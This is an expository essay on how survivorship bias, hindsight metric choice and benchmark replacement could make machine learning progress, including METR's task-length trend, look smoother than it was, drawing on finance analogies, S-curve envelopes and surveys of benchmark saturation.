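# Selection and survivorship bias in reading machine learning history as smooth progress

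## What smooth progress means, and three ways the record could mislead

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program works out how to do a task from examples, instead of following steps a person wrote. The methods behind its gains have changed several times, sometimes so completely that researchers abandoned the previous generation's tools. Yet many charts of its progress show a single steady climb.

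The most cited of these charts comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of computer tasks, mostly in software and machine learning research, and then finds the task length at which each AI system succeeds half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports METR's finding that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitting the leading systems at an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The paper disputes what METR infers from this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds a possible speed-up in 2024. Over the same years developers moved from training ever larger models to teaching models to reason at length, yet a single line runs through both kinds of model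 on METR's chart.

Progress may really be that regular, or the way people have kept the record may make it look regular. The second possibility would be a case of survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough, or did well enough, to get into the record.

### A short chronology of the drivers

A period's driver is its main source of performance gains, and a driver switch is a change from one main source to another. The earliest driver was hand-written rules, which engineers produced by drawing knowledge out of human experts and writing it down in if-then form. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* dates this period from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s. As databases grew in the late 1980s and 1990s, the field moved to statistical learning on designed features. To predict pneumonia, for example, a person decided which signs in the medical records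 might matter, and an algorithm worked out from past cases how much each one counted. Deep networks, which consist of many layers of simple adjustable units, removed much of that handwork by finding useful features in raw images or sound. Their era began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, count as the first of three recent breakthroughs. The transformer, a network design from 2017, opened the way to large pretrained models, which learn to predict the next word across huge quantities of text and can then do many different tasks. For about a decade, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the gains came largely from bigger training runs. The latest driver is reinforcement learning combined with long reasoning, in which developers reward a model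 for correct answers and the model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was the first prominent model of this type.

A new driver of progress does not stop the old one. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) credit reinforcement learning with the recent gains, but also point out that the four largest training runs up to then all produced models published in 2025. A change of driver also does not always bring a new paradigm, meaning a broad approach to building AI with its own methods and community. Reasoning models, for example, are still neural networks, and many of the same people build them.

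So the number of switches depends on who counts. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* lists four paradigms and leaves out the game-playing search programs of the 1950s and 1960s. Lu and colleagues list three breakthroughs in fourteen years. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay, lists six landmark discoveries, from neural networks in the 1950s to long reasoning in 2024. These differences matter when the lists are used for forecasting rather than only for teaching. A forecaster who wants to know how often AI gets a new driver, or how long it takes to get one, has to rely on a list like these. The list then serves as a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate, so a different list gives a different rate.

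### Benchmarks and the curves drawn from them

Most charts of progress are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is a collection of labelled photographs, scored by the share that a system labels correctly. A state-of-the-art curve plots the best score reported so far against time.

A curve of record results can never fall, because a system that does worse than the record doesn't change it. Some selection therefore happens before anybody chooses which benchmark to show. METR's trend line has a similar filter. Ge and colleagues count 28 models in METR's study, of which 15 had the state-of-the-art label when they refitted the trend.

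The curve can go flat, though, for different reasons. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, separate three: methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have hit the ceiling. The last of these is saturation, when the top systems all score close to the maximum and the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets the threshold at 90%. Stagnation is a flat curve with the ceiling still far off. The ceiling may be below 100%, since a perfect system loses points if some of the official answers are wrong. The floor may be above zero, since random guessing averages 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. We can infer almost nothing about the speed of the field from saturation, but we might infer a good deal from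 stagnation if people were still trying to improve their scores.

### Three claims inside one word

When someone calls AI progress smooth, the claim could be any of three, and writers slide between them.

One meaning of smooth progress is that there are no large jumps, meaning no single step takes the curve far above its earlier trend. The natural way to measure a jump is in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by 2 points a year and the next year's best system adds 20, the extra 18 points are a jump of nine years. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) seems to use this meaning when it describes the trend as "steady rather than sudden".

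A stronger claim is that the rate is constant, which means adding the same number of points each year on an ordinary axis, or multiplying by the same factor each year on a logarithmic one. METR's line is logarithmic. It has the form log *h* = β₀ + β₁*d*, where *h* is the task length and *d* is the model's release date, so the doubling time is constant at (log 2)/β₁. A doubling every seven months multiplies *h* by about 3.3 a year.

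The remaining claim is that forecast errors are small. Someone who extended the trend line at an earlier date, using only the data available then, would have come close to what happened. The blogger joelbkr, who works on METR's measurements, reports in *Straight lines on graphs* that most people who trust the lines began as sceptics and were persuaded after extending the lines had predicted events better than their own guesses did. This testimony is about forecasts, and it could be true of a jagged series, just as shopkeepers can forecast the jump in sales every December.

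A made-up example shows how the three differ. Suppose a score starts at 10, gains 2 points a year for five years to reach 20, and then begins to accelerate.

| Year | Score | Gain in the year | Score if last year's gain had repeated | Line drawn in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 | 22 |
| 7 | 27 | 4 | 26 | 24 |
| 8 | 32 | 5 | 31 | 26 |
| 9 | 38 | 6 | 37 | 28 |
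| 10 | 45 | 7 | 44 | 30 |

From year 6 on, the score rises by one point more each year than it did the year before. That extra point matters most in year 6, when it equals half a year of progress at the previous rate, so the series has no real jump. But its rate isn't constant, since the yearly gain grows from 2 points to 7. Someone who predicts each year that last year's gain will repeat is never off by more than a point. Someone who extends the year 5 trend to year 10 is off by 15 points, or seven and a half years of progress at the old rate. A claim of "small forecast errors" is therefore of little use unless it specifies how far ahead the forecasts were made.

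Real data allow the same confusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits the same measurements in two ways, with a single straight line and with separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models, where the reasoning line starts with a one-off jump. The single line is smooth in all three senses, while the pair shows a jump and a change of rate.

### Three ways to get a tidy record

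The suspicion about the record comes in three versions, and each names a different stage at which something may drop out.

Benchmark replacement is the practice of dropping a benchmark, usually after saturation, and charting progress on a harder one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives the standard example: leading models passed 90% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and evaluators had to write harder tests. The practice is reasonable, and Ott and colleagues argue that it is necessary because a saturated benchmark that stays in use hides real gains. But the successive charts are misleading when read as one continuous climb. They don't show how much harder each new benchmark was than the last, or whether some benchmarks were dropped because progress had stalled.

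Hindsight metric choice means picking the measure of progress after seeing which measures gave a tidy curve. A dieter who records weight, waist, resting pulse and daily steps, then frames whichever graph came out straightest at the end of the year, has not lied, but she could not have said in January which graph it would be. The same choice is possible with the invented series above. Plotted in points on a linear axis, it bends. On a logarithmic axis it is nearly straight, because a curve that grows by 16.2% every year from 10 to 45 stays within about 7% of every score. The logarithmic axis looks like the obvious choice after year 10, but it would have been an odd one in year 5, when five gains of exactly 2 points had given a perfect line on a linear axis.

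The worry is an old one in technology. A reader's comment under joelbkr's post quotes Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law on the regular growth of computer chips is named, as saying that people had stretched the term to almost anything about semiconductors that looks straight on semi-log paper. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on the dispute between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether AI will advance gradually, gives a sharper version. The essay describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it directly. The year it goes from 5 to 15 yields a minor paper, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Later somebody finds the right metric and correctly plots a steady tripling all along, but that would have helped nobody at the time.

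The remaining bias is paradigm dropout, which means leaving stalled approaches out of the cases used to estimate a trend or a base rate. Similarly, if you interviewed only the owners of restaurants that had lasted twenty years, you would usually hear about steady custom with a few bad winters, because you would miss the owners who had closed. In accounts of AI, stalled approaches tend to appear, if at all, as background to a later success. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an influential short essay, describes four such cases, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built in human knowledge, which helped for a while, until a more general method with more computation beat it. The essay would have no place for a problem on which the old approach stalled and no new one arrived, which is the case a forecaster most needs to count. Which approaches are included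 also depends on when the list is made. Lu and colleagues remark that today's dominant paradigm spent decades as a minority programme that most of the field had written off, so a list of promising approaches from those decades could easily have left it out.

These selection effects need not make progress look smooth. Histories of science collect breakthroughs, so they select for jumps. Whether progress looks gradual or sudden then depends on which cases someone picks. The same Astral Codex Ten essay calls the resulting exchange of analogies "reference class tennis", in which one side argues that AI will come slowly because the Industrial Revolution did, and the other that it will come fast because the atomic bomb went from impossible to city-destroying in a day.

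### What depends on it

People already use the trend line to plan. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts systems from many benchmarks on one capability scale and finds a rise of 0.55 units a year. It projects a further 1.65 units over the three years to October 2028, but cautions that reasoning models may already have changed the trend. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* concludes that because progress is steady, institutions can plan for what is coming. Three years is long enough for the driver of progress to change again, since about two years passed between the public success of chatbots and the first reasoning models.

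If the steadiness is an artefact, earlier switches only seem to have passed without a pause, because the flat stretches vanished with the benchmarks and approaches that showed them. Extending the line through the next switch is then less safe than it looks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Ge and colleagues argue that extending METR's curve means predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to sustain it, and that a decade in which they were common does not guarantee another.

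If progress really is steady across changes of method, a forecaster can almost ignore those changes. The Astral Codex Ten essay with the six discoveries makes this argument against people who think that today's language models will stall and that advanced AI is therefore far away. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a number of years can expect to last about as many again. The transformer is nine years old. Under the usual form of the rule, the chance of waiting more than *x* further years for an equally large advance is 9/(9 + *x*). This is three quarters at *x* = 3, so there is a one-in-four chance of such an advance within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a one-in-four chance within a little over five years. The essay predicts that the new method will start where the old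 one gave out and improve at the same rate. A sceptic who accepts this would forecast nearly the same progress as everyone else, perhaps with a short delay. The argument depends mostly on the rate staying the same, and the evidence for that is the record of past switches.

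## Theory: how selection can smooth a curve, and when the smoothness is real

The record of past switches is only as reliable as the rule used to select its cases. We can't rerun the history of AI with a different record-keeper, but we can invent a simple world, set the odds, apply a rule for which cases historians keep, and see what chart results.

### Keeping only the survivors

Suppose there are 80 paradigms, and in each decade a separate coin toss decides whether each one gains 10 points or nothing. After three decades, about ten will have gained every time, because the chance of three heads in a row is one in eight. If historians write only about those ten because people still use them, every history will be a straight line rising 10 points a decade. But past gains don't affect the next toss, so in the fourth decade about five of the ten gain and five stall. The average gain is then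 5 points, half the rate in the histories.

The filter doubled the apparent rate of progress, since the 80 paradigms together averaged 5 points a decade. It also removed the pauses, which matters more for the question of smoothness. A forecaster who misjudges only the rate will still expect occasional flat decades, but one who has read only the histories of surviving paradigms has never seen any.

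A looser filter distorts less:

| Rule for getting into the record | Share of paradigms kept | Recorded gain per decade | True expected gain in the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8 in 8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Gained in at least one of three decades | 7 in 8 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Gained in at least two | 4 in 8 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Gained in all three | 1 in 8 | 10.0 | 5 |

Coin tosses are the worst case, because a paradigm's past then has no bearing on its future. Real paradigms probably differ in quality. Suppose that half of them have a 70% chance of a gain in each decade and the other half only 30%. Then 93% of the paradigms that gain three times in a row come from the better half, and their expected gain in the next decade is 6.7 points. That is more than the 5 points expected of an average paradigm but well below the 10 in the survivors' record. How much to discount a survivor's record therefore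 depends on how much paradigms differ, and you can't estimate that without data on the failures.

Finance researchers worked out a general version of this problem in the 1990s. *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) starts from the fact that studies of past returns include only the securities that lasted long enough to enter the sample. In its model, as Goetzmann describes it in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (2000), a market's value follows a random walk with upward drift, meaning that it moves in unpredictable steps but tends to rise. A market whose value falls to a certain floor disappears permanently. The higher the floor, the more the average return of the surviving markets overstates the true average.

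Markets that never touch the floor grow at an average rate of μ coth(μ*x*/σ²), where μ is the true yearly drift of the logarithm of the price, σ is the standard deviation of its yearly steps, and *x* is the distance above the floor on the log scale. Because coth is very large near zero and approaches 1 as its argument grows, a surviving market far above the floor grows at close to the true rate, and one just above it grows much faster. With a drift of 5% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, a survivor whose price is 25% above the floor grows on average at 18% a year, one at twice the floor at 7%, and one at eight times the floor at 5.1%. Survivors near the floor grow faster only because the markets that fell to it are missing from the data.

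So a surviving series tends to start fast and slow down, and Brown and colleagues conclude that its average return is higher at the beginning than near the end. If this kind of survival had shaped the curve of AI progress, the curve should decelerate, but METR's trend line, if it has changed at all, sped up in 2024. Survival could still account for missing pauses. Goetzmann explains that surviving series look as if something pulls them back towards a normal level after a bad spell, because series that drifted to extremes were less likely to last. For the same reason, a field that recovered from each of its slumps looks resilient whether or not it is.

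### How large the bias was in stock markets

Most estimates of long-run share returns come from the United States. To see how typical that was, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share price indexes for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. From 1921 to 1996 American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the highest rate of any country, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Before dividends, a sum grows about 23-fold over 75 years at the American rate and doesn't quite double at the median rate.

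That gap overstates the problem for some purposes, because a median gives a tiny market the same weight as a big one. Goetzmann reports that markets outside the United States, weighted by the size of their economies, grew by 3.39% a year, less than a point behind. He judges this difference too small to explain the "equity premium puzzle", which is why shares have beaten safe assets by more than standard theories of risk can justify. Anyone who averages over AI paradigms faces the same choice of weights. Counting every abandoned research programme the same as deep learning would lower the average a lot. Weighting each one by the people and money behind it would probably lower it much less, although expert systems had plenty of both.

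Looking only at survivors can also hide bad outcomes without changing the average much. LeCompte, who reviews investment research, summarises a later study by Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, which covers 39 developed countries from 1841 to 2019 and includes periods when markets were interrupted. An investor who held shares for 30 years had a 12.1% chance of ending up with less than she started with after inflation. The same simulation on American data alone gave a chance near zero. Yet the ending values were similar, at $7.34 for the pooled countries and $8.03 for the United States. If AI is similar, the survivors' record might be a fair guide to the usual speed of progress but a very poor guide to how often it stops.

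The choice of starting date can also introduce selection bias. Many of the developing-country stock markets that investors in the 1990s considered new had a long history but had gone unnoticed for a time. For 11 of them, Goetzmann and Jorion had data from before the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, counted them as open to investors. Returns were 1.3% a year before that point and 23.7% a year after it. Goetzmann allows that the economies may really have changed, but he advises checking that before forecasting from the later years alone. Similarly, a chart of neural network progress that starts with AlexNet in 2012, because that is when things went well, leaves out the decades in which the same family of methods disappointed people.

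### Picking the straightest of twenty lines

Choosing a metric in hindsight can make progress look smooth even if no failures are left out. Suppose that 20 independent metrics each have a 1 in 10 chance of looking straight by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and on average two do. Somebody who publishes one of those has plotted it correctly, but a reader who doesn't know about the metrics that didn't look straight will take the straightness for a property of AI.

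Five benchmarks, a linear or logarithmic axis, and two possible starting years are enough to give 20 charts. Those charts would not be independent, though, which lowers the chance of a lucky straight line. If they amount to only five independent charts, the chance drops from 88% to 41%. AI metrics tend to move together, because a better model usually scores better on many tasks at once, so I would treat 88% as an upper figure.

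The 1 in 10 is as high as it is because each year's systems start from the previous year's. If scores instead scattered at random around a fixed average, a long straight climb would almost never turn up. The simplest description of yearly progress is a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's value plus a fixed gain μ and a random amount with standard deviation σ. A lucky extra point in one year stays in every later value, so the path wanders only slowly from its upward line and looks like a trend with a bit of noise.

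The usual measure of fit, R², rewards this. Over *n* years the random part leaves an average squared distance of about σ²*n*/15 from the best-fitting line. The total variation is about μ²*n*²/12 from the drift plus σ²*n*/6 from the random part. So

R² ≈ 1 − (σ²*n*/15) / (μ²*n*²/12 + σ²*n*/6).

If the drift equals the standard deviation, the value falls in about one year out of six, so the process is not steady. Yet R² after 20 years is about 0.96. If the drift is 1.4 times the standard deviation, R² is 0.98, the figure METR reports for its own line.

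The drift in this model is real, but nothing pulls the path back toward the fitted line, so the close fit makes forecasts look more accurate than they are. If μ and σ are both 1 point, someone who forecasts ten years ahead by adding the average yearly gain to the last value will typically miss by 3.9 points after 20 years of data. That is about three times the 1.2 points or so that separate the past values from the line, which a reader might take as the likely forecast error. The miss is larger because the forecast period adds ten new random steps and 20 years of data are too few to estimate the average gain precisely. Econometricians have long warned about such fits. *Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond's survey of statistical models for technology trends, cites a 1997 paper by Entorf on random walks with drift that has "Nonsense Regression" in its title.

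### A frontier that really is steady

Suppose that five independent paradigms each have an even chance, in any decade, of producing an advance that the whole field can adopt. The field stalls only if all five fail in the same decade, which has a chance of 1 in 32, even though each paradigm on its own stalls half the time.

Here a forecaster is right to extend the line. If an advance brings 10 points, the expected gain for the next decade is 9.7 points, compared with 5 for the coin-toss survivors. The two cases could look exactly alike on a chart of three decades.

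The steadiness depends on a supply of candidates. With two paradigms instead of five, the field stalls in one decade out of four. Or suppose that each of the five can deliver only one advance before it is used up, and that nobody comes up with new ones:

| Decade | Chance of an advance with five live candidates every decade | Chance if each can succeed only once and nobody adds more |
|---|---|---|
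| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% |
| 3 | 97% | 49% |
| 4 | 97% | 28% |
| 5 | 97% | 15% |

A chart of the first decade doesn't help tell these columns apart. A chart of the first two decades doesn't help much either, because even when the field is running out, it advances in both decades about three times in four.

The model also assumes that an advance in one paradigm becomes the starting point for the others. If nothing carries over, the frontier is whichever paradigm is ahead. If five paradigms start from zero, the best will have reached 24.6 points on average after three decades, or about 8 a decade, and over a longer period that rate falls towards the 5 points a decade of a single paradigm. In AI, the amount carried over has varied between switches. Reasoning models kept nearly everything from the pretrained language models they were built on. Neural networks used almost none of the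 rules that engineers had written into expert systems, although they benefited from faster computers.

Those computers are also a reason to doubt that the candidates are independent. Sutton's examples in *The Bitter Lesson* all depend on cheaper computation, so one shared input may have sustained several drivers, and a problem with that input would affect them all at once. If a shared problem has a 20% chance of blocking all five paradigms in a given decade, the chance of an advance falls from 97% to 77.5%, and adding more paradigms can't raise it above 80%.

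### The envelope of S-curves

By the 1960s, technology forecasters pictured this kind of frontier as an envelope of S-curves. A single technology often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near some ceiling. When another technology does the same job better, its S-curve starts low and passes the old one. The envelope is the smooth curve that touches each S-curve in turn. Robert Ayres, an American physicist and economist who wrote the textbook *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969), defended forecasts that extend the envelope.

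The envelope can be straight even when none of the curves that form it is. In a made-up example, technologies A, B and C have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, and each reaches half its ceiling ten years after the one before. All three follow the logistic formula *K*/(1 + e^(−0.5(*t* − *m*))), where *K* is the ceiling and *m* is the year the technology reaches half of it.

| Year | A | B | C | Best available |
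|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 50 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 92 | 76 | 92 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 99 | 500 | 500 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 99.9 | 924 | 924 |

The best available value grows tenfold every ten years, so its envelope is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Growth is uneven over shorter periods, with a factor of 1.8 in one five-year stretch and 5.4 in the next. The regularity comes entirely from my two assumptions, that each ceiling is ten times the last and that each newcomer arrives ten years after its predecessor. If C had arrived a decade late, the best value would have stayed just below 100 from year 15 until about year 25.

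Strictly speaking, nobody can draw the envelope before the next curve exists, because a line can't touch a curve that isn't there. In year 10, a forecaster has A, the first half of B's rise, and a technology C that scores 6.7 when B scores 50. C looks like a failure, and from the scores alone nobody could distinguish it from the approaches that really will fail.

Advocates of the method reply that they don't need to know the next technology. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a survey for NATO's aerospace advisers published in 1977, Hetman describes their assumption that development gathers a kind of inertia, so that a better system takes over before the old one has reached its limits. He says the method's main advantage is that it avoids the saturation you get by forecasting from one technology alone. A variant he calls the functional capability curve plots the best performance at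 some job by any technique. METR's task length is this kind of measure, since it ignores how the AI system works.

Hetman had doubts as well. He expected the envelope itself to bend into an S-curve in the long run, and he remarked that the literature had been using the same examples for a decade. The second complaint is about selection, because if only a few functions, such as vehicle speed, give a clean envelope and every textbook prints those few, the reader cannot tell how many functions somebody tried and dropped.

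Vehicle speed has turned out to be a poor example of an envelope curve. Hetman reprints a chart on which an envelope runs from steam trains through aircraft to chemical rockets, with a nuclear rocket and an interstellar spacecraft marked further up, on an axis that ends in 2000. No nuclear rocket had flown by then. Another of his charts extends the speed of American combat aircraft in two ways, along the exponential trend and along an S-curve that levels off at orbital velocity, 17,400 miles an hour. Both were wrong. The F-35, which entered service in 2015, has a top speed of about Mach 1.6, slower than the American fighters of the 1960s. Designers could have built faster aircraft, but air forces had come to care more about other things, such as stealth. An envelope can't represent a loss of interest, which Ott and colleagues give as one of three reasons a benchmark curve goes flat.

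Ayres later lost confidence in the trend of economic growth, even though the same inertia argument supported it. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) recalls his defence of envelope curves and then discusses seven drivers of past growth in rich countries, including the division of labour, trade, and the move of unpaid farm and household work into the paid economy. He thought the industrial world had largely used up four of them, and that the biggest gains in turning fuel into useful work had come before 1970. He expected growth to slow further unless there was a scientific breakthrough or a radical change of policy, and wrote that American growth could soon stop. It has continued in the twenty years since, apart from two recessions.

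The envelope forecast rests on the assumption that another curve will come, while his list of exhausted drivers rests on the opposite assumption, that the drivers you can name are all there are. Arguments that AI must stall because today's methods are running out rely on the same assumption as the 2006 argument and have the same weakness. Judging that a driver is running out is also harder than it looks. At a tenth of its ceiling, a logistic curve is still only 10% below a pure exponential, and *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort 2026), an Oxford thesis on energy technology, reports biases in the standard ways of estimating S-curves even when the rise is visible.

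New candidates may not arrive purely by luck. In the foreword to an earlier report by Ayres, Thomas Lee of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis compares technological innovation and economic growth to the chicken and the egg, since each produces the other. When an old method levels off, researchers and investors look for a replacement, which would make arrivals more regular than independent coin tosses. But past growth partly funds the search, so a long enough stall would reduce the number of candidates just when the field needed them.

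### Telling an artefact from a frontier effect

The cleanest test of whether selection smoothed a curve is to put the missing cases back. In the world of 80 paradigms, restoring the 70 lost histories cuts the average gain from 10 points a decade to 5. In the world of five paradigms, adding the failures changes nothing, because the line plots the best result rather than an average. METR's line plots the best systems on a common set of tasks, so paradigm dropout cannot have directly changed its shape. Choosing the metric in hindsight could have, and so could choosing 2019 as the start. The test is harder to run on a curve that combines several benchmarks, because the restored cases need a common scale, which benchmark linking tries to provide.

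How you came to see the curve also matters. Three decades of unbroken gains have a 91% chance if a field has five live candidates and a 12.5% chance if it has one. If you had picked the field beforehand, the record would therefore favour five candidates over one by about 7 to 1. But suppose somebody looked over eight fields and showed you the steadiest. With one candidate per field, at least one of the eight would have a perfect record 66% of the time. With five per field, this would be almost certain, so the same record would favour five candidates by only about 1.5 to 1. Most people who plot AI's progress took an interest because it was going well, so I'd put its record nearer the second case than the first.

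A frontier that passes both checks still needs its causes examined. Hetman advises forecasters to "get behind the trend", find the factors that produced it, and attach any sign of change in them to the forecast as a warning. For AI, that would mean listing now the approaches that could take over from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and leaving them on the list if they fail. In the five-paradigm model, the next decade's progress depends on these approaches, while steady past progress is evidence about earlier ones.

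### Selection that exaggerates jumps

Some filters instead make steady progress look uneven. Suppose yearly gains all come from the same distribution, with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1. A historian who writes up the five best years in a hundred will describe gains of about 4 points each, twice the average, and people will probably have found an explanation for each. Reporting thresholds can also do this. If a score rises by 2 points every year but researchers publish only when they can beat the record by 10, the published record will show a 10-point jump every five years and no change in between.

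Survivorship can also make erratic approaches look better than they are. Brown and colleagues found that it produces a false link between risk and return, and the example of the 80 paradigms can show how. Suppose they have steady rivals that gain exactly 5 points every decade, and a record includes only paradigms that gained in each of three decades. All the steady paradigms enter the record, with gains of 5 points a decade. Only an eighth of the coin-tossing paradigms enter, with gains of 10. A reader would conclude that erratic research programmes advance twice as fast as steady ones, although both kinds have the same expected gain.

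Selecting cases by an event also distorts the record of the years before it. Companies usually split their shares after the price has gone up, and studies of splits find that the shares did unusually well beforehand. The samples leave out shares priced below their earlier average, and Brown and colleagues show that this exclusion is enough to produce the rise. A history of AI breakthroughs can show the same effect, since an approach that was doing badly was less likely to get the staff and computers needed for a breakthrough. The years before a breakthrough can then look like a build-up to it even if nothing in them predicted it.

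## Surveys of benchmarks: which are used, which saturate and which are dropped

Nobody has a full list of the tests that AI researchers have written, used and abandoned, but two teams have compiled partial lists. Ott and colleagues gathered computer vision and language benchmarks up to 2022. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 language benchmarks in current use. If record-keeping has made the history of AI look smoother than it was, some of what the records left out should appear in these surveys.

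### Most benchmarks get little use

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a public website that collected benchmark results from research papers. A copy from July 2022 gave them 3,765 benchmarks (2,447 in vision and 1,318 in language) for 947 tasks. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates. The rest have too few dates to show a trend, since a straight line fits any two points.

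Even among adopted benchmarks, use was very uneven. Of the language datasets whose first results date from 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others together. To find out what made a dataset popular, researchers compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones. Seven of the popular datasets had a public leaderboard, and none of the others did. Half of the popular ones had a first or last author from a leading university or company, compared with a fifth of the others. These groups are small, but the differences suggest that a benchmark's place in the record depends partly on who published it and how well they promoted it.

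Papers With Code also missed most of the record scores. Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read 365. Fourteen reported a new record, which implies about 291 in the whole collection. Papers With Code had 95, or roughly a third. Because this estimate rests on only 14 papers, a 95% confidence interval for the coverage would run from a fifth to a little over half. Like a high threshold for publishing, these gaps make progress look more jagged than it was.

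### Three shapes of curve

To compare the shapes of progress, Ott and colleagues kept only state-of-the-art curves with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which have several scoring rules. They flipped the curves on which lower is better, carried each record forward until the next one, rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, and brought all the curves to a common length. A self-organising map, a type of neural network that places similar items near each other, then sorted the curves into three groups.

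| Shape | Curves | Share | A benchmark with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet (recognising objects in photographs) |
| Early rise, then flat | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (recognising human actions in video) |
| Long flat stretch, then a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS (classifying proteins) |

Fewer than half of the curves rose steadily, and more than a fifth made most of their gains late and suddenly. Ott and colleagues conclude that gains on particular tasks are hard to predict.

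The counts are less certain than they look. A self-organising map produces at most as many groups as its user allows, so the three groups are a convenient way to sort the curves and may not be distinct types. The rescaling also removes the score at which a curve went flat. A benchmark where progress stopped at 40% looks the same as one where it stopped at 99%, so the group of 378 mixes stagnation with saturation. Some flat curves may also have risen later. The data end in mid-2021, so a benchmark that stalled in 2019 and took off in 2023 would count as an early rise followed by a flat stretch.

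### What the entry rule leaves out

The rule of five entries over a year is sensible, because two or three points are too few to show the shape of a curve. But it keeps only 17% of the benchmarks, and they are not a random sample. Only new records count as entries, so a benchmark whose first score nobody beats has one entry and is dropped. The rule also drops a benchmark that one system solves in a single leap, because it has only two entries, and one that researchers beat five times in eight months and then abandon.

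The rule therefore removes the flattest and most sudden histories, and keeps benchmarks that improved in several steps over a fair length of time. It is stricter than it sounds, because the website held only about a third of the record scores, so a benchmark would typically have needed about 15 real records to show five.

This filter favours smooth curves, yet 57% of the benchmarks that passed it did not show steady growth. Missing records have the opposite effect, because they make several small steps look like one big one, and we can't tell from the data which effect is larger. We also can't count the 3,111 excluded benchmarks as failures of AI, because in many cases people probably never tried the test again.

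### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five of these documents and had a reasonably current leaderboard, then added some others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English.

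The five-report rule favors benchmarks that survived. It leaves out a test that developers reported twice and then dropped, whether because their models had beaten it or because the scores were embarrassing. The leaderboard rule leaves out tests that everybody has given up on. The share of the 60 that is saturated therefore applies only to popular, long-lived benchmarks.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the amount of luck in their scores. A model that would get 80% of all possible questions right won't get exactly 80% on a particular set of them, and the smaller the set, the further off it can be. For a score *s* on a test of *n* questions, they estimate the standard error, the typical size of this luck, as

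SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / √*n*).

The paper combines the standard errors of the first- and fifth-ranked models into SE_Δ = √(SE₁² + SE₅²), then divides the gap between their scores by it to get *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE_Δ. The saturation index is e^(−*R*²), which equals 1 when the top five are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. The paper counts an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. At 0.7 or more, the gap is less than about 0.6 SE_Δ.

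On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The combined error is 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and the saturation index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

The formula divides by √*n*, where ordinary statistics would divide by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because test sizes run from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest tests would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. The 500 questions of MATH-500 therefore count as about 22. With all 500, the error shrinks to 0.7 points, *R* rises to 1.4, and the index falls from 0.92 to 0.14, which is low saturation on the paper's scale. When the team used *n* throughout, the ranking stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their category.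 Using *n* can only lower the index, so 29 is a generous figure, and the ranking is more reliable than the total.

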